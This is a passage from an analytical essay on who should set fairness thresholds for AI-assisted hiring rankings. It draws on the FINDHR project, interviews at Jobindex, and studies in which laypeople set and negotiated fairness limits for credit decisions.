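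The panel was part of the closing conference of FINDHR, a three-year EU project on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring that focused particularly on intersectional groups. In *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline*, Maddii (2025) reports what the speakers said. One was Anna Via, head of AI at InfoJobs, Spain's leading job board, which had tried two of the project's tools. The first was a dashboard that showed exposure, diversity and bias for different job categories. The second reordered candidates so that the company could see how fairness adjustments affected the whole ranking.

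Maddii calls the results "highly encouraging" but gives no figures for how much the ranking changed, how much quality it lost or how much disparity InfoJobs would accept. The evidence is mostly the reactions of sales staff, product teams and clients, who wanted to be able to measure fairness. Larger clients with diversity officers were especially keen. This suggests that some employers would use a threshold if they had one, but not that the trial made hiring fairer.

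Other employers should not set the threshold, because they would be deciding how much disparity to allow against groups they do not want to hire. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed staff at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. Some described customers who did not want recent graduates or people close to retirement. Others described companies that did not want women with small children or women of an age to take maternity leave.

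A legal minimum could deal with such companies while letting others set stricter limits. It would not control whom employers choose from the ranked list, and Sühr and colleagues found that some employers apply their own ideas of balance when they choose. A platform's decision affects far more people than an employer's. If InfoJobs chose one threshold for its whole site, it would set policy for a large part of the Spanish job market.

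The FINDHR speakers agreed that humans remain legally and morally responsible for what these systems do. They said developers, human resources staff and policymakers share responsibility for reducing discrimination, and they thought the choice of measure should depend on the context. They also wanted domain experts, industry practitioners and legal scholars to work together on a catalogue of measures. They did not include job seekers in that group, although the project's technical work started from interviews with affected people in seven European countries, according to the University of Amsterdam, a project partner. Many interviewees felt powerless, and some had received automated rejections outside working hours despite strong qualifications.

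The project's guides, as described in AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”*, divide the work similarly: one helps developers build fair systems, another shows how to audit them, and a third explains how to monitor systems already in use. People who audit or monitor a system need to know when a pattern is bad enough to require action. Sharing responsibility is reasonable, but it doesn't determine whose threshold applies when a developer would accept a ratio of 0.75, an employer 0.7, and applicants nothing below 0.9.

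### Regulators

A regulator can settle that kind of disagreement. Its rules bind every employer, so a company that accepts a stricter limit doesn't lose out to competitors that ignore it. In a democracy, voters also have some control over the people who appoint the regulator, which they don't have over a software company.

The case for a public standard is particularly strong for intersectional groups. WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) argues that most legal and technical measures cover only one attribute at a time. Without clear, mandatory intersectional measures, a vendor can call a system "fair" when it still discriminates against the most marginalised applicants. Few developers or employers would voluntarily adopt a test that their competitors can skip.

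Official thresholds have a discouraging record, though. The American government is withdrawing the four-fifths rule after a change of administration, and Jafta and colleagues showed that a single threshold can wrongly fail one population and pass another. Official rules can also conflict. The shortlist fails the four-fifths rule but easily passes the American courts' test of "two or three" standard deviations, which Regoli and colleagues trace to *Castaneda v Partida*.

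A regulator could avoid some of these problems by setting a procedure instead of a number, as Jafta and colleagues propose. It could, for example, require each employer to declare a limit in advance, explain it and publish the result. Someone would still have to judge how much disparity is tolerable.

### The people affected

A threshold that is too loose harms applicants, but until recently researchers had rarely asked them to set one. Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people without AI training who could one day be subject to automated credit decisions. They came from 10 countries and 11 types of profession, and almost half had applied for a loan before. Most were under 30.

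Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a prototype program. The program showed a simple model's decisions about 200 loan applicants from German Credit. The model was right 76% of the time. Participants did not learn how the model would rate them, because earlier research had found that people think a system is fairer when it favours them.

They first chose which of the 20 features in the data the model should not discriminate on, and ranked the ones they chose. They then picked or invented a fairness measure for each one and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%. Finally, they could change their order of priorities.

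Participants chose about six features on average. Gender and foreign-worker status were chosen most often, by 21 people each, followed by age, with 20. But 15 people chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants and ten chose the purpose of the loan. One participant called the use of telephone records "just nonsense". Anti-discrimination law protects none of these last three features, and developers who work with this dataset usually check only gender, age and foreign-worker status.

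Participants made 128 pairings of a feature with a measure. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. Under this measure, a decision should stay the same if only the feature changes. They built their own measure 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions and is the idea behind the four-fifths rule.

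The table gives the average limits for four of the most common pairings. Equalized odds compares groups separately among people who deserve good credit and among people who don't. Conditional statistical parity compares people who are alike in some relevant way, such as their savings.

| Feature | Measure | People who chose it | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6.00% |
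| Telephone | Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Dependants | Conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.50% |
| Foreign worker | Equalized odds | 5 | 3.20% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that these people were stricter than AI experts, who commonly allow 10% or 20%. The comparison is rough because the percentages measure different things. The experts' 20% comes from the four-fifths rule and is a shortfall in a ratio, while their 10% is a gap between groups. The 6% for age means that up to 12 of the 200 applicants could get a different decision if only their age changed. The 3.20% for foreign workers is a gap between groups, so it is comparable to the experts' 10%, but it comes from only five people. Limits for the invented measures ranged from 0.5% to 40%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for different measures may not be comparable.

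Participants also gave up nothing by choosing a strict limit. The researcher explained that a higher percentage meant "the more unfairness you are saying you can live with", which makes a low number sound virtuous. Luo and colleagues don't describe showing participants how a stricter limit would affect accuracy or other applicants. Some participants started at zero and then relaxed their limit when they thought about what was feasible, so seeing these effects might have led them to relax it further.

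Luo and colleagues left four of the 30 people out of these results because their views were about how to train the model rather than its outcomes. The four thought a lender should look only at whether someone could afford the loan, and two of them added that everyone should go through the same test. Excluding them makes sense for the study, but a public body setting a real threshold could hardly ignore about one person in eight, especially people who might object to any correction.

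Participants favoured counterfactual fairness, but a ranker can satisfy it for gender and ethnicity and still shortlist no minority women, for example if it marks candidates down for career breaks and minority women have more of them. Regoli and colleagues also cite surveys of 2,157 online workers, who mostly thought it fair to use a feature if it made predictions more accurate. If every accurate predictor is legitimate, very little counts as indirect discrimination. People who want strict limits on unfairness may therefore prefer measures that miss much of the disparity between groups.

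All 26 participants completed the tasks and could explain their choices, although nine said that understanding the fairness measures took considerable time and effort. Developers could object that the measures are too technical for the public, but these difficulties are a reason to present the question better. Developers, who habitually borrow 0.8 as the threshold, hardly choose more thoughtfully than the participants did.

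### What people in hiring want

People might judge a ranked list differently from credit decisions, because credit applicants don't compete for a fixed number of places. Kaya and Bogers come closest to testing this. They interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, where Kaya works: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five representatives of companies. Near the end of each interview, they described a list of 20 qualified candidates recommended by a computer and asked how a recruiter should judge whether the list was fair.

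Almost all of the 40 participants said that candidates must be qualified, and many wanted to compare the list with the pool of qualified people. One participant explained that if five of 25 qualified candidates were women, it would be normal for one in five of the people contacted to be a woman. Only one participant fully supported equal quotas, and others worried that strict quotas would exclude better-qualified people.

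Under this rule, the definition of "qualified" can matter as much as the threshold. If all 100 applicants for the job with 20 places are qualified, minority women should get about five places, but the actual list includes only four. If only 50 applicants are qualified and ten of them are minority women, their fair share is four, which is what they got. Kaya and Bogers caution that qualifications can themselves reflect past discrimination, so whoever writes the job requirements also influences the result.

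One recruiter said that 18 women in a list of 20 would be a problem if the pool was half women. An even split would be ten, so this recruiter's limit lies between ten and 18, but Kaya and Bogers did not ask participants for a limit. Several participants also brought up the order of the list. One recruiter admitted to getting distracted at around the 20th CV, which is where the minority women were in the running example's list.

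When Kaya and Bogers asked people what fairness meant, most talked about treating individuals according to their qualifications, but the same people started comparing groups when they had to judge a list. A survey about thresholds could therefore get stricter or looser answers depending on which question comes first.

Online discussions show what job seekers care about with less prompting from researchers. He, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, collected 216,441 posts from a large Reddit forum about jobs. A text classifier identified 28,567 as about fairness in hiring, and two of the researchers analysed 870 posts in detail. Job seekers complained about discrimination by age, sex and ethnicity, but also by appearance, location and family. Some thought these factors combined, for instance to disadvantage single mothers. Job seekers also complained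 about how recruiters interpreted qualifications and about the imbalance of power between applicants and employers.

People on a forum can be wrong about why an employer rejected them, and He and colleagues did not look for opinions about how much disparity is acceptable. But the posts bring up appearance, location and family status, which a developer working from a list of protected attributes could miss. Adding these to gender and ethnicity would create many more intersectional groups, most of them very small.

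### Negotiating an answer

If affected people disagree, they could try to persuade each other. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, tested this with 18 people without AI training, using the same credit data. Each participant first spent an hour learning about eight fairness measures, choosing a top three and setting limits on unfairness. The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences, and gave each team an hour to agree on a measure. They told the teams that everyone had to approve the result, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion.

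After the first team voted to eliminate the less popular measures, three members wanted conditional statistical parity for intersectional groups and three wanted counterfactual fairness, because group measures could favour one of two people with the same income. A supporter of the group measure replied that looking only at individuals was selfish. The team settled on the group measure for everyone, with counterfactual fairness as a second check for people who complained.

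In the second team, everyone explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the team would accept only a unanimous decision. One member then proposed checking fairness for groups first and then for individuals, and the others agreed after adding a second measure of individual fairness. In the third team, one person was absent and two speakers dominated the debate. The team chose to check counterfactual fairness first, then fairness for intersectional groups defined by at least age and gender.

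All three teams reached agreement by combining measures. They also all wanted to protect intersectional groups, which gives some support for making intersectional checks standard. But their compromises are incomplete because they didn't negotiate thresholds. Regoli and colleagues explain that different kinds of fairness measure generally can't all reach perfect equality at once, although several may be attainable together if some disparity is allowed. Whether a combined rule is possible can therefore depend on how much disparity is tolerated, which the teams never discussed.

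The limits participants set on their own varied widely. For groups defined by one attribute, they accepted an average gap of 9.3 percentage points, with answers from 0 to 30. For intersectional groups, the average was 13.0 points, with answers from 0 to 32. The paper reports that no two people gave the same set of limits, but its table shows two people with the same set. Ten people thought some unfairness was unavoidable in practice, while five wanted none. One person suggested starting from the legal limit and adjusting it after seeing what a change would gain and lose.

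Although 13 of the 18 participants preferred to check intersectional groups, participants were more lenient about these groups overall. Most of the difference comes from seven people who set a looser limit for them. Ten set the same limit for both kinds of group, and one set a stricter limit for intersectional groups. Four participants explained that checking more factors at once needed more leeway.

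They had a point, because the same threshold would be stricter for intersectional groups. *EARN Fairness* defines the intersectional gap as the largest gap between any two intersectional groups. On the shortlist it is eight percentage points, compared with four for gender and four for ethnicity. A somewhat higher threshold for intersectional groups may therefore protect minority women just as well.

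Negotiation works best in small groups, as Luo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge. For hundreds or thousands of people, they suggest online discussions or elected representatives. One team deadlocked and two speakers dominated another, and similar problems could arise when more is at stake.

### Asking about a ranked list

Both threshold studies were about yes-or-no credit decisions. The 2026 study had participants set limits on single features, and the 2025 study had its participants set one limit that covered all intersectional groups. Neither measured how uneven a ranked list people would accept, or whether they would want a special limit for minority women.

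A study of what people consider a fair ranking should ask about places on a list instead of percentages, because the same percentage-point gap gives different ratios at different selection rates. If a lender approves 70% of one group and 64% of another, the gap is six points and the ratio is 0.91. If an employer shortlists 24% and 18%, the gap is still six points, but the ratio is 0.75. Participants could see a list of 20 people chosen from four equally qualified groups of 25, and say how few minority women on it would make them object.

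They should then see longer lists. Someone might accept three minority women among 20 but object to 30 among 200, although the selection rate is the same. This person is allowing for chance and may not accept any real disparity. Someone who accepts both lists would probably tolerate a real disparity. A regulator would need to know which view people hold, and a single question about a short list can't distinguish between them.

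The order of the list should also vary. Participants could compare a list with four minority women in ranks 1 to 4 and the same list with those women in ranks 17 to 20. If they object only to the second, a threshold for the impact ratio won't reflect their concern, and the researchers should ask them for a threshold based on exposure instead.

Participants should see what is lost with each change to the list. If a fifth minority woman joins, they should see her qualifications, those of the person she replaces, and the effect on the quality of the list. Ideally, they would not know which of the two they might be. The study should include some lists on which both candidates are equally good and others on which the person who leaves is clearly stronger, because a limit that people support only when it doesn't lower the quality of the list isn't much use to an employer.

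To learn what people consider fair to intersectional groups, researchers could show participants the gerrymandered list of ten majority-group women and ten minority-group men and ask whether it is acceptable. They could also ask whether a limit should apply to the worst-treated group or to the average gap, and whether participants would still want the same limit with 18 groups instead of four.

### Hearing from a very small group

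After collecting the answers, someone has to combine them. Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest taking the most common answer, negotiating, or trying to satisfy everyone. The individual limits in *EARN Fairness* show how much the method matters:

| How to combine the 18 answers | Limit for single attributes | Limit for intersectional groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.3 points | 13.0 points |
| Median | 9 points | 10 points |
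| Most common answer | 5 and 10 points, tied | 10 points |
| Strictest answer | 0 | 0 |

If the 20 places went to seven majority men, five majority women, four minority men and four minority women, the largest gap in selection rates would be 12 points. This list would meet a threshold set at the average of the 18 participants' answers but not one set at the median. Satisfying every participant would require exact equality, because two accepted no disparity, and exact equality is impossible with 22 places and four groups of equal size.

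Using an average also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants a limit of five points can pull the average down further by answering zero. This usually doesn't affect the median, since both answers fall below it.

None of these methods gives much weight to a small group. Suppose 98 of 100 participants would accept a gap of ten points, and the other two, who belong to the group most at risk, would accept a gap of only two points. The average answer is 9.84, and the median and the most common answer are both ten. A larger random sample would include more members of the small group but leave their share of the vote at 2%. To make the disagreement visible, researchers would have to recruit extra people from small groups and report their answers separately before combining them with the rest.

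Giving every group equal weight would help. In this example, counting the small group equally with everyone else would lower the average limit to six points. But the result would depend on how the researchers divided people up, and with thousands of intersectional groups, a group of one person could count as much as a group of a million. Giving each group a veto would protect its members completely but risk the kind of deadlock the second team ran into. Alternatively, a group's members could set a stricter limit for their own group, within a range everyone has agreed on beforehand.

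One participant's experience suggests that discussion can give a minority more influence than averaging does. *EARN Fairness* had only one Black participant, a woman from Jamaica. She accepted a gap of ten points for intersectional groups. If she had accepted no gap, the average accepted gap would have fallen only from 13.0 to 12.4. In her team's negotiation, however, she proposed the compromise that ended the deadlock. A single case can't show that this would happen often, and in a team with two dominant speakers she might have had no influence.

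Some groups are so small that no meeting will include a member. An advocacy organisation could speak for these groups if it has consulted their members. Otherwise its threshold would be a guess, like the preferences that Rahman and colleagues assumed for their imaginary stakeholders.
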